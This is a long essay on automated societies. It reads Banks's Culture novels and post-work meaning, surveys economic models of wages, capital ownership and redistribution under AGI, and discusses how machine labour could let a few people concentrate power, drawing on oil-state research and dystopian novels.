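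Jacobs, by contrast, reads the Culture as liberalism made "as large as possible". It lets its own people live, look and love as they please, but it also favours other civilisations that share its values and tries to influence those that don't, which reminds him of George W. Bush's plans to spread American democracy. Its war with the Idirans destroyed fifty-three planets and half a dozen stars. Raven's blog post *cultural critique commencing* (November 2026) adopts Jacobs's reading for a new study of all Banks's science fiction. Raven thinks left-wing fans and free-market technology magnates both admire the Culture because they are closer to the liberal centre than they would like to believe.

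These readings conflict less than they appear to, because the Culture can be communist in who owns things, anarchist in having no state, and liberal in how it treats individuals. Scholars also debate whether it is a utopia or an empire, but Damnjanović argues that it could easily be a utopia for its citizens and an empire to its neighbours.

Jacobs asks who suffers for the Culture's way of life, which matters to anyone deciding whether to live there. He compares Special Circumstances to the locked closet in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. In *Look to Windward*, the Culture's meddling has set off a civil war that killed billions of Chelgrians. The novel ends with a Culture weapon hunting down a Chelgrian enemy and killing him with seemingly pointless cruelty.

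In reply to a question about exploitation, Banks told Roberts that the Culture at its worst is like the lady of the manor taking baskets of food to poor villagers. But the lady's husband may have helped to make the villagers poor, while the Culture didn't create the troubles it tries to relieve. It differs from Omelas in that respect, because its citizens would be just as well fed if every other civilisation were happy.

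People in the Culture might be less content in a galaxy with no suffering, however, if good works abroad are what make them feel useful. Jacobs concludes that "Utopia requires enemies". People in need could serve the same purpose, but a utopia that depends on other people's suffering is only a little more comforting. An automated society alone on its planet would have nobody else to conquer or rescue, so it couldn't be accused of imperialism, but it would have to find its sense of purpose at home.

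### What people would live for

Contact's good works are a weak source of purpose for most citizens. Someone who has never met an agent can feel proud of what Contact does, as a football supporter feels proud of a win, but Contact would have achieved the same without that person. Even the agents may be unnecessary. The blog post *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* calls Special Circumstances a sham, because the Minds could build avatars that would do the job better than any of the humans in the books.

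Ziller, a Chelgrian composer living in the Culture, makes a harsher complaint in *Look to Windward*. He says that people there removed nearly every danger from their lives and then found those lives "so hollow" that they had to invent imitation terrors. Banks disagreed. He told CNN that most people's struggle for existence is a boring grind that he would happily trade in. He also wrote that "we make our own meanings, whether we like it or not", which would apply to people today as much as to the Culture's citizens.

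Some readers take the citizens' deaths as evidence for Ziller. Most people in the Culture live for 350 to 400 years and then die, although they could live indefinitely. A commenter on the dystopia essay argued that if a midlife crisis led a tenth of forty-year-olds to kill themselves, we would spend billions on a cure. Banks's citizens think death gives shape to life, and nobody has to die at a set age. Some choose biological immortality, and others go into storage until something interesting happens. If the Culture overruled those who choose to die, for their own good, it would be open to the blogger's complaint about control.

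Heath attributes the problem to the loss of work. Most people complain about their jobs but get much of their sense of achievement from them. In the Culture everything is a hobby that you could stop without changing anything, and he argues that hobbies "cannot give meaning to a life, precisely because they are optional".

Bernard Suits, a philosopher of games, had defended a life of this kind in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there by hand. The rules forbid this, and the golfer accepts them because they make golf possible. Efficiency was never the point, so a machine that moves the ball better doesn't make golf less worth playing. Suits thought that in a society of complete plenty, where nothing needed doing, game playing would be the essence of life and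 the main institutions would foster "sport and other games".

Heath mentions Suits and assumes that a life of games is, at some level, not serious. Suits saw this danger himself. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people in Utopia who decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than the ones computers make, and finally ban the computers. Chess gives some evidence for Suits's side, since people still play it and care who wins, long after programs overtook the world champion. But chess players also have families, bills and usually jobs, so their example can't show that games would be enough on their own.

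In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left to do if superintelligence turned out well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, utopian writers have mostly described what Bostrom calls shallow utopias, in which problems such as scarcity and sickness remain but society handles them better. Bostrom is more interested in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody's effort is needed for any practical purpose.

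Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, *Deep Utopia*, explains how this differs from losing paid work. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and considers it a fairly superficial problem, which a society could deal with by teaching people to enjoy art, nature, sport and conversation. A woman who no longer has a job can still run to keep fit, study to learn French and bring up her son. In "deep redundancy", she no longer needs to do these things either. Tiny robots exercise her muscles while she sleeps, and an AI edits the French directly into her brain. *A Solved World*, a review in Arena Magazine, adds that an AI nanny might bring up her son better than she could. Even relaxing loses its point if an implant can produce the satisfaction without her having to move, as The Independent describes.

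Bostrom is still optimistic. He argues that such lives could contain far more pleasure and beauty than ours, and that AIs could set people absorbing challenges, which he calls "artificial purpose". On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people whose efforts are redundant could not do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough for a meaningful life, and that a deep utopia would give people more chances to do so. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but unfinished, because Bostrom doesn't say how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning or systematically defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals.

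Bayesian Investor's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) questions whether everyone needs a purpose. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and the reviewer thinks this is a better argument than Bostrom's main ones, though Bostrom mentions it only briefly. The reviewer also suspects that Bostrom is describing the worries of people like himself, academics in rich Western countries. If so, some of the problem might fade as people's values changed, although a society that relied on this would have to ask who was changing those values.

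The Culture no longer has paid work, but it stops some way short of Bostrom's deep utopia, mainly by choice. Banks wrote that its people had spent whole eras living mostly in virtual reality and altering their bodies, and had then gone back to something more traditional. In *Use of Weapons*, a scholar of alien religions also cleans tables. He explains that his research is never finished, but "when you clean a table you clean a table". He knows a machine could have done it and still feels he has achieved something, so on Banks's account people can take satisfaction in a job without being needed for it.

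People can also be needed in ways that better machines wouldn't change. Jacobs points out that Gurgeh, who can have any object he likes, cheats at a game to avoid losing to a much younger player, and spends much of the novel wanting a woman who doesn't want him. Jacobs treats these as signs that scarcity never quite disappears, but they also give Gurgeh reasons to do things himself. He has to play if he wants to win honestly, and a Mind's charm is no substitute for his own if he wants the woman's affection. Many of the reasons people have for visiting a friend or keeping a promise also depend on who does it, and these reasons would survive in any automated economy whose people still cared about that.

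## Who gains when machines do the work

Nobody in the Culture needs an income, because nothing there has a price. People in a country that automated its economy next year would still have to pay for food and rent, and most adults now get that money from wages. The labour share is the fraction of a country's income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of land and capital (machines, buildings, software and anything else people have made for use in production). In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the labour share at about 60% over several centuries. Much of the difference between a good automated future and a bad one depends on whether that share shrinks and, if it does, who gets the income that workers lose.

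### When machines do part of the work

Suppose an accountant spends nine-tenths of the day on sums and forms and one-tenth advising clients. If software takes over the sums and forms, the accountant can advise ten times as many people, so the fee can fall while the accountant's income rises. This works if clients want much more advice at the lower price. If they want only a little more, a few accountants can serve everybody and the others have to find different work. Imas mentions telephone operators, whose jobs disappeared between 1920 and 1940. They found other work, but it generally paid less.

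For a whole economy, the result depends on how fast automation spreads compared with how fast people build machines. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this as a race in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do every task people can do). They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need for each. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks depend on one another, so extra output from one is of little use without more from the rest.

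Automating another task affects wages in two ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also pushes the people who used to do the task into the work that is left, where they compete with everyone already there. The first effect is larger at the start and the second is larger later on. People earn more than machines only while

capital per worker > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ),

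where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital per worker, this holds until machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks. After that, the tasks only people can do no longer keep everyone busy. Some people go back to tasks that machines also do, and everybody earns what a machine would.

With one unit of capital per worker, the wage in Korinek and Suh's formula rises by about 46% while machines take over the first 30% of tasks, then falls back to its starting level by the time they can do half. With ten units per worker and tasks that depend more on one another, the wage rises nearly sevenfold until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon drops by about 85%. Rising wages during automation are therefore poor evidence that wages will not fall later.

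Korinek and Suh also simulate four futures, each starting with a labour share of 66%.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages nearly keep pace |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; growth reaches 18% a year |
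| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 as people build more capital |

The wage stays above zero even after a collapse. With the settings in these simulations, it falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. In the two AGI scenarios it then stays at 0.5 permanently, because the model leaves out every kind of technical progress except automation. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, workers and machines both become more productive and wages eventually rise faster and faster, so the collapse is a firmer result than the claim that wages stay low.

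### The wage ceiling

Once a machine can do all of somebody's job, the wage for that job cannot stay above the machine's cost for long. If a machine translates novels as well as a human translator for $3 an hour, a publisher has little reason to keep paying the translator $40, unless readers care that a person did the work. This limit on the wage is above zero because machines cost something to run and their owners could use them for other things.

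Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computing power keeps growing and computers can do any work if they have enough of it. Each person's wage settles at or below a ceiling, which is the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo suggests that some jobs, such as those in crafts and hospitality, might stay human for good because the economy can grow without needing ever more of them. Their wages would still be subject to the ceiling, since employers would automate the jobs if wages rose above it. Therapists would have a ceiling too, but it could be higher because a machine might need an enormous amount of computing power to make up for lacking a human touch.

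People who expect that humans will always have work often cite comparative advantage, a principle from the economist David Ricardo. A lawyer who types faster than any typist still hires one, because the lawyer's time is worth more in court. Similarly, even if machines were better than people at everything, they would be more useful in some jobs than in others, which would leave some work for people.

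The principle of comparative advantage does not guarantee that people's work would pay enough to live on. Suppose that in an hour a robot can bake 100 loaves or draw 100 house plans, while a person can bake ten loaves or draw one plan. The person should bake, because they are less far behind the robot at baking than at drawing. But an hour of their baking saves only six minutes of the robot's time, so if the robot costs $5 an hour, the person can earn only 50 cents an hour.

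Restrepo adds that people can't count on keeping any essential job to themselves. The supply of computing grows and the supply of people doesn't, so an essential job that only people did would hold back everything else, and someone would profit from automating it. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, which requires only one of two trading partners to specialise. Even the 50 cents assumes that hiring a person causes no trouble. In the interview, Patel suggests that humans might be too slow and unreliable to fit into firms built around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people.

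Restrepo argues that total wages in an AGI economy would never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, work as they used to and earn more. The argument holds only if human skill and computing are the only scarce resources. If the group also needed land, it would have to outbid the machines' owners for it.

Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing at all, whereas workers today use a great deal of equipment. A group of workers that left the automated economy would have to rent its tools at whatever price that economy would pay for them. Wages can therefore fall by two-thirds in Korinek and Suh's simulations without contradicting Restrepo. In their model, the wage after full automation equals what a worker would earn if machines could do nothing, and today's workers earn more than that because they already work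 with machines.

### A small share of a large total

Workers can earn more even as their share of income shrinks. Suppose a country's output is 100 and its labour share is 60%, so wages total 60. Output then grows by 15% a year for 20 years, slightly slower than in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, and the population stays constant.

100 × 1.15²⁰ ≈ 1,637

60 ÷ 1,637 ≈ 3.7%

Total wages fall below their starting 60 only if the labour share drops under about 3.7%. If the share fell to 10%, total wages would nearly triple to 164, while owners' income would grow about 37-fold, from 40 to 1,473.

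With slower growth, workers have much less protection. At 2% a year, output would reach only 149 after 20 years, and total wages would fall below 60 once the labour share dropped under about 40%. Automation that replaces people without adding much output therefore threatens wages more than the same amount of automation would during a boom. Patel raises this possibility in the interview, using Molly Kinder's term, the "messy middle". Trammell thinks it could happen, but only in a narrow range of cases, because technology able to replace so many workers would probably also raise output quickly.

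So far, the fall in the labour share seems to have helped raise wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that this fall accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is still above the level that would maximise wages. But their theory, like Korinek and Suh's, has a turning point, and once the labour share is below that level, further falls reduce wages.

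In Restrepo's model, the labour share eventually approaches zero because computing keeps growing after wages stop. By his figures, this seems a long way off. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers at 10²¹, citing an estimate from 2023. At the lower figure for the brain, eight billion people have about 80,000 times as much computing power as those computers. Restrepo cites 10⁵⁴ as a possible long-run total for computers, which would make the human contribution negligible.

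### Whether people stay necessary

All these results depend on how much work machines can eventually take over. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, think that "weak links", the tasks that machines still do badly, will slow economic growth. Stanford slides on their model (2026) give the example of software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. On their reasoning, an infinite amount of software today would make the country only about 2% richer, because everything else would still take as long as before. That calculation holds the uses of software fixed, but software that could run a laboratory or a building site would remove some of the weak links.

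A summary from Princeton (2026) gives three long-run outcomes of the model. If machines take over every task, income becomes infinite in about two centuries and labour's share of it falls to zero. If people permanently keep some tasks, growth slows and capital's share falls to zero, leaving nearly all income to workers, because nearly all spending goes on the tasks that are still scarce. In the baseline, human tasks dwindle but never disappear, and capital keeps about a third of income, much as it does now. Explosive growth takes decades to arrive in all three.

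Imas thinks those tasks may be ones where customers want a person. A patient might be happy for software to do all of a doctor's paperwork and analysis but still pay extra for a human to deliver the diagnosis. In one of Imas's experiments, people bid real money for an art print, and they valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. Imas admits nobody has the data to say how many jobs are like this.

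Trammell expects such jobs to remain a small part of the economy. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people with all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share. Trammell also points out that people who never tire of buying machines will save more than people who prefer human company, so in the long run they will own most of the wealth and their spending will decide what the economy makes.

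A country could also reserve jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest and judge "nostalgic" if society reserves them for people after machines could do them. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that starts to hold back automation in year 14 can keep wages growing instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all it could have had.

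### Who owns the machines

If wages dwindle, people will have to live on what they own or on what owners give them. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* revived the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution intervene. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra hammers are of little use without extra workers to swing them. As the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. If machines could work without people, they would stay useful however many there were, and this correction would end.

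The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans owe at least as much as they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to match that for wealth, about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

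The mix of assets people actually own would make inequality worse. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce robots or electricity. The fastest-growing companies are often private, so small investors can't buy into them. The rich also save more of their income, which widens the gap every year. Poor countries would suffer too. For 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones by giving underused workers better equipment, and they would lose that advantage once production didn't need workers. A basic income paid to residents of a rich place like California would not help people in poor countries like Malawi.

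Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's rising share of income need not reach 100%. People keep building machines only while the return covers wear, obsolescence and the reward savers want for waiting. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete quickly. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want another 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. If returns fall below that, investors stop adding machines, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

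Korinek and Suh's simulations happen to meet this condition, because they assume that machines in a fully automated economy earn 50% a year forever. Putting Albrecht's figures into their growth formula would cut long-run growth from 18% a year to 8.5%, and any return below 33% would stop growth altogether. Nobody knows the true return, since no economy has ever had factories that build more factories without human help. If capital's share of income settled at 80%, workers would still get 20%, far above the 3.7% threshold in the illustration, provided that output had grown as much.

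In the blog post *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but doubts the unstated ones. These are that humans, not AIs, will own the capital, that humans will be able to control it, and that governments will keep enforcing property rights over fortunes the size of galaxies. He also questions whether inequality would matter in such a rich world, and would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth while someone else owned Andromeda. His main reservation is that great wealth turns into political power. This is a good reason to consider how much people receive separately from how much power they have, since transfers could make everyone comfortable while a few families still owned everything.

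### What stays scarce

Even with generous transfers, people would still compete for land, minerals and energy. These resources limit what machines can make, and Korinek and Suh find that their limited supply also hurts wages. When their model includes a resource in fixed supply that accounts for 10% of production, wages peak after about 10 years, even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years, people earn no more than machines. The fixed resource makes each extra machine less useful, so people stop building enough machines to keep labour scarce.

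Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5% of the world's income now goes to the owners of natural resources. They expect this share to stay low for a long time, then rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Space itself is still cheap. An American can buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture for the price of a typical house. Most of the price of a city flat pays for being near other people, and machines can't add space in a city centre as easily as they can build more flats.

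Position is scarcer still, because machines can't put everybody in the top tenth. Technology therefore can't satisfy everyone's relative needs, Keynes's term for desires to be above one's neighbours. If a town has 100 beach houses and everyone's income rises tenfold, the houses become more expensive, but the same number of families live in them. People may also be paying partly for rarity. When Imas told bidders that there would be 500 copies of the human-made print instead of one, they offered much less for it, but the number of copies made no difference to their bids for the AI print. Post-scarcity in ordinary goods would still be possible, but a basic income that covered food and clothes many times over might not cover the rent in a popular city.

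### Ways to share the gains

Banks wanted planners to distribute goods without money, but most economists who discuss AI would keep markets and give people money or shares. Trammell recommends treating how a government raises revenue and how it distributes that revenue as separate questions. A universal income and shared ownership are ways to distribute it, and taxes on capital, consumption or land could fund either.

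The cost depends on when the payments start. In the illustration, replacing all the original wages would take 60% of output in the first year but 3.7% after 20 years. Giving everyone the country's original average income would take 6.1% after 20 years. Zvi's claim that a very small tax could support everyone is therefore plausible after a boom, but such a tax would do little for someone who loses a job before the boom.

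Universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes it as expensive and possibly harmful to productivity today, but perhaps necessary if machines do nearly all the work. The paper recommends considering a link between the payment and total output or capital. In its illustration, a payment without this link falls from 30% of output to less than 2% after 20 years. Recipients could still buy at least as many ordinary goods as before, but they would fall far behind in any competition for land.

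Elon Musk promises a more generous version, which he calls "universal high income". Jersenius (2026) reports in *Framtiden är ljus i Elon Musks socialistiska paradis* that Musk told The Economist that in ten years AI would do all the work, and people on a citizen's income would be free to spend their time on family, friends and hobbies. The arithmetic above suggests that a high income would be affordable if output grew as fast as Musk expects. Making it universal is harder, because growth alone gives nothing to people who own nothing, so a government would have to tax the owners or the owners would have to choose to pay.

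Imas worries that people who can't work and rely on a government cheque will be at the mercy of whoever is in office. He sees an advantage in universal basic capital, which *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes as giving every citizen an equity stake, because shareholders have property rights, and cancelling those is more drastic than cutting a benefit. But shares take time to pay much, so they would do little to help someone laid off six months later. The government also has to pick the right shares. If it gave everyone shares in today's leading AI company and an unknown robotics firm took over the market, they might become worthless. Trammell suggests using a broad tax to buy shares for everybody, and Restrepo mentions treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns.

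Recipients could also sell their shares and spend the money. Today someone who does that can rebuild their savings from their wages, but in an automated economy they and their children might never recover. Trammell and Patel think a limit on how fast people can spend their capital might be necessary if there is no other redistribution. The limit would protect people from ruin by taking away some of the freedom that makes owning shares better than receiving a cheque.

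Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances, to keep ownership from concentrating. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying for it. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they would fund fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines would produce and earn less.

That objection is strong while people and machines work together, the period that most concerns Albrecht, but weaker after full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage then no longer depends on how much capital there is, so a capital tax can't lower it, though it would slow growth. With their settings, a 25% tax on capital income after depreciation would reduce long-run growth from 18% a year to 13%. Trammell and Patel accept that capital taxes would harm growth more than they do now, but think the taxes would be worth it.

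Capital can also leave a country that raises taxes. An investor with equal holdings in two countries might respond to a tax rise in one by putting all new money into the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, or after a year if it earns 100%. Robot factories don't need a local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate their taxes, but they expect this to become harder, because a country that attracted most of the world's capital might soon be too powerful for the others to punish.

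Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Trammell and Patel consider taxes on land and other natural resources too small to control inequality, because they can't raise more than those resources earn. But such taxes could still pay for a basic income. In the illustration, 5% of output after 20 years is about 82, which is more than total wages at the start.

Changing who receives the profits may have little effect on how fast firms automate. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate too much because each one saves on wages while sharing the resulting loss of customers with its competitors. A proportional tax on profits doesn't change this, because the most profitable choice before tax is still the most profitable after it. Neither does a basic income. A charge on each task a firm automates could reduce automation by making it less profitable. A government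 that wanted both to slow job losses and to support people who lost their jobs would need a separate policy for each.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that consumption taxes could be a main source of revenue once AI displaces workers. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving in a fully automated economy. But it would let ownership keep concentrating. Korinek and Lockwood also point out in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that the tax requires distinguishing AI services that people enjoy from machines that produce other things. A household robot that cooks dinner and also assembles goods for sale would fall into both categories.

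Consumption taxes could fail later if autonomous AI systems produced most output and used much of it to expand, leaving human consumers with a small part of the economy. For that stage, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI systems themselves, and they compare setting the rate to deciding how much to harvest. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people prefer income now to a larger income later.

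## Dystopias in which a few people control the machines

A basic income or a tax on capital lasts only as long as the government keeps it. Governments may look after people out of kindness, but they also need people to do the work, pay taxes and carry out orders. This need gives people bargaining power, known as economic leverage. If machines did the work, brought in the revenue and carried out orders, whoever commanded them could treat everyone else well or badly and lose little either way.

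### How people could lose their leverage

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten those in charge, through votes or revolt. A government funded by income tax gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and courts. Silicon Valley companies did their engineers' laundry because a rival might otherwise have hired them away.

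In this account, private-sector jobs disappear first. Firms stop hiring beginners, which causes less trouble than sacking people, and as AI improves they do without managers too. Workers lose their wages and also the bargaining power they had from being able to strike. A mayor has to negotiate quickly when a city's train drivers strike, but not if software drives the trains.

As wages dwindled, governments would have to get more of their revenue from the companies that owned the machines, and ministers would have more reason to please them. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In Drago and Laine's example of schools, parents might still want human teachers, but educating a child would no longer earn the state anything, so the state would have less reason to pay for the school.

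Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that even dictators depend on other people to keep them in power. Tax inspectors and prison guards can work slowly, leak documents or resign, and soldiers can change sides. Once machines replaced all these people too, laws on free speech and fair trials might remain, but a ruler who broke them would no longer risk a general strike, a fall in revenue or a mutiny.

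Most pensioners do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. But votes decide who governs only because officials and soldiers accept the result. In an automated state, pensioners would keep their influence only if the machines, or the people commanding them, also complied with election results.

Changes in weapons have shifted power between rulers and ruled before. Drago and Laine cite research on the Bronze Age, when good weapons were so scarce that a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary people, and power spread more widely. Robot armies would concentrate power, as bronze weapons did, if only a few governments or companies could build them. Drago and Laine admit that cheap drones might instead help rebels defeat existing armies, though they doubt that the result would be better.

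### Orders that nobody can refuse

In August 1991, coup leaders in Moscow wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament building. Commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

A ruler who needs many people's help gives each of them a chance to refuse. Suppose a crackdown needs 20 commanders, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it.

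0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The crackdown then goes ahead about a third of the time. If one commander with the same scruples controlled robots that always obeyed, it would go ahead 95% of the time. Real commanders influence each other, and one who sees colleagues obeying is more likely to obey, so the true difference could be much smaller. But the possibility of refusal can protect people even if nobody ever refuses. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, count defections from the security forces among the risks of repression, and a ruler who fears them has a reason to offer opponents concessions instead.

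Automated surveillance would let a ruler deal with opponents before they became numerous enough to need an army. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), members of the ruling Party can be seen and heard through telescreens in their homes, but they never know whether anyone is watching. Most of the poor don't have a telescreen. If one person could follow 20 screens, it would take 1.5 million people, working in three shifts, to watch a population of ten million around the clock, and those watchers would need supervision too. Software that could interpret speech and pictures could watch everyone all the time, without the risk that human watchers would sympathise with the people they watched.

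Such software would most harm the kind of opposition that rulers take most seriously. Eibl and Hertog argue that brief protests rarely change a government's policy for long, while organised movements that can recruit members and plan over several years sometimes do. Those movements must start with a few people finding one another and staying in touch, which constant surveillance would reveal.

### *Player Piano*, *Manna* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*

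Vonnegut's *Player Piano* is set in Ilium, New York, where managers and engineers learned during a war to run the factories without the men who had gone to fight. They recorded the movements of a skilled machinist, Rudy Hertz, and used the tape to run lathes without him. Machines now test everybody, and people who score too low for an advanced degree mostly join the army or a public works corps nicknamed the "Reeks and Wrecks". They have houses, appliances and medical care, but hardly anything useful to do. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has borrowed the novel's title for part of an essay on AI's risks.

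A basic income would do little for these people, because they already have most of what it would buy. They are also worse off than the Culture's citizens, who have no necessary work either but live among people in the same position. In Ilium, a small group keeps the interesting jobs and the prestige, and lives across the river from everyone else. Even that group is insecure. The engineer Bud Calhoun loses his job after he invents a device that can do it. Vonnegut's rebels eventually smash the town's machines, but they enjoy making things work, and before the novel ends some of them are repairing a drinks machine and so starting to rebuild the system that made them useless.

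Marshall Brain's *Manna* describes two societies with much the same technology. In the United States, software called Manna first directs fast-food workers through headsets, and robots later replace them. According to Basic Income News' *Review of Marshall Brain, “Manna”* (2014), the country ends up warehousing its surplus workers in humane but highly restricted conditions. The other society, the Australia Project, belongs equally to all its members. Robots make whatever members order, members pay only for the resources used, and nobody has more than anyone else. Brain's narrator escapes from an American dormitory because his father bought him a share in the project years before, but people whose parents bought no share have to stay.

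Brain emphasises the difference in ownership, but there is another. Members of the Australia Project have a computer implant, Vertebrane, that can take control of their bodies. The narrator asks what would stop somebody from seizing the system and turning everyone into zombies. His friend Linda replies that Vertebrane learns, as a mind does, instead of blindly running programs, and that it has "a far more rigid moral code than most human beings do".

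Her first reason is weak, because people also learn and some of them still join cults. Her argument depends mostly on the second, which Brain assumes, just as Banks assumes that the Minds are kind. If Vertebrane obeyed whoever controlled it, equal shares would not protect anyone. A good version of the Australia Project therefore needs both fair ownership and machines that refuse harmful orders, and such machines are safe only if they judge well which orders to refuse.

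Orwell's world is poor, and its people still work. Three great powers, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, fight a permanent war that none can win. The main character, Winston Smith, reads a forbidden book that explains why. Machines could have ended hunger and overwork, but people with leisure and education would have realised that they didn't need their rulers. War uses up the goods that would have made them comfortable. O'Brien, a Party official, later tells Winston that he helped write the book and that its description is true. He also says that the Party wants power for its own sake.

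In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston places his hopes in the "proles", who make up 85% of Oceania's population and don't belong to the Party. They do the heavy work, so they could bring the country to a halt if they acted together. They would lose that power if Oceania were automated. The Party might also no longer need its constant war, since it would have less to fear from people with free time if it could watch everybody and do without their labour.

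### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine cite as evidence rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. By their figures, oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's government revenue. Such a government can fund itself without a productive population, and often spends little on developing one. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and its owners still need people to extract it and to staff the army and the ministries.

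The comparison is best supported where it concerns democracy. Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. The usual explanation is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and buy off opponents, while people who pay heavy taxes demand a say in how the government spends the money. In an experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor their officials more closely, but a "windfall" treatment did not.

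*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) challenged this research using data going back to 1800. Haber and Menaldo thought earlier studies had mistaken other lasting differences between countries for the effects of oil, and they found no resource curse. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the curse was absent only until the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

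Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised the oil industry in the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI on politics would also depend on who received the income. Private companies own most advanced AI today, and the oil studies provide little evidence about a country in which those companies become richer than the state.

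Smith and Waldner are more sceptical in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They think the political curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped some new democracies elsewhere to survive. Indonesia and Mexico both produced a lot of oil and still became democracies at the end of the twentieth century. Ross also reports mixed results for countries that were already democratic. Other minerals don't consistently have the same political effect as oil, and nobody has carefully tested why, so it is hard to know whether income from AI would affect politics as oil income does or as copper income does.

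The evidence that oil makes ordinary people poor is weaker. Ross has little doubt that Saudi Arabia is far richer than it would have been without oil, and rulers who buy off opponents usually have to give them something. Results vary widely between countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and one man had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell by 94% in Oman, from 159 to 9 per thousand births, and by 59% in Equatorial Guinea, from 263 to 109.

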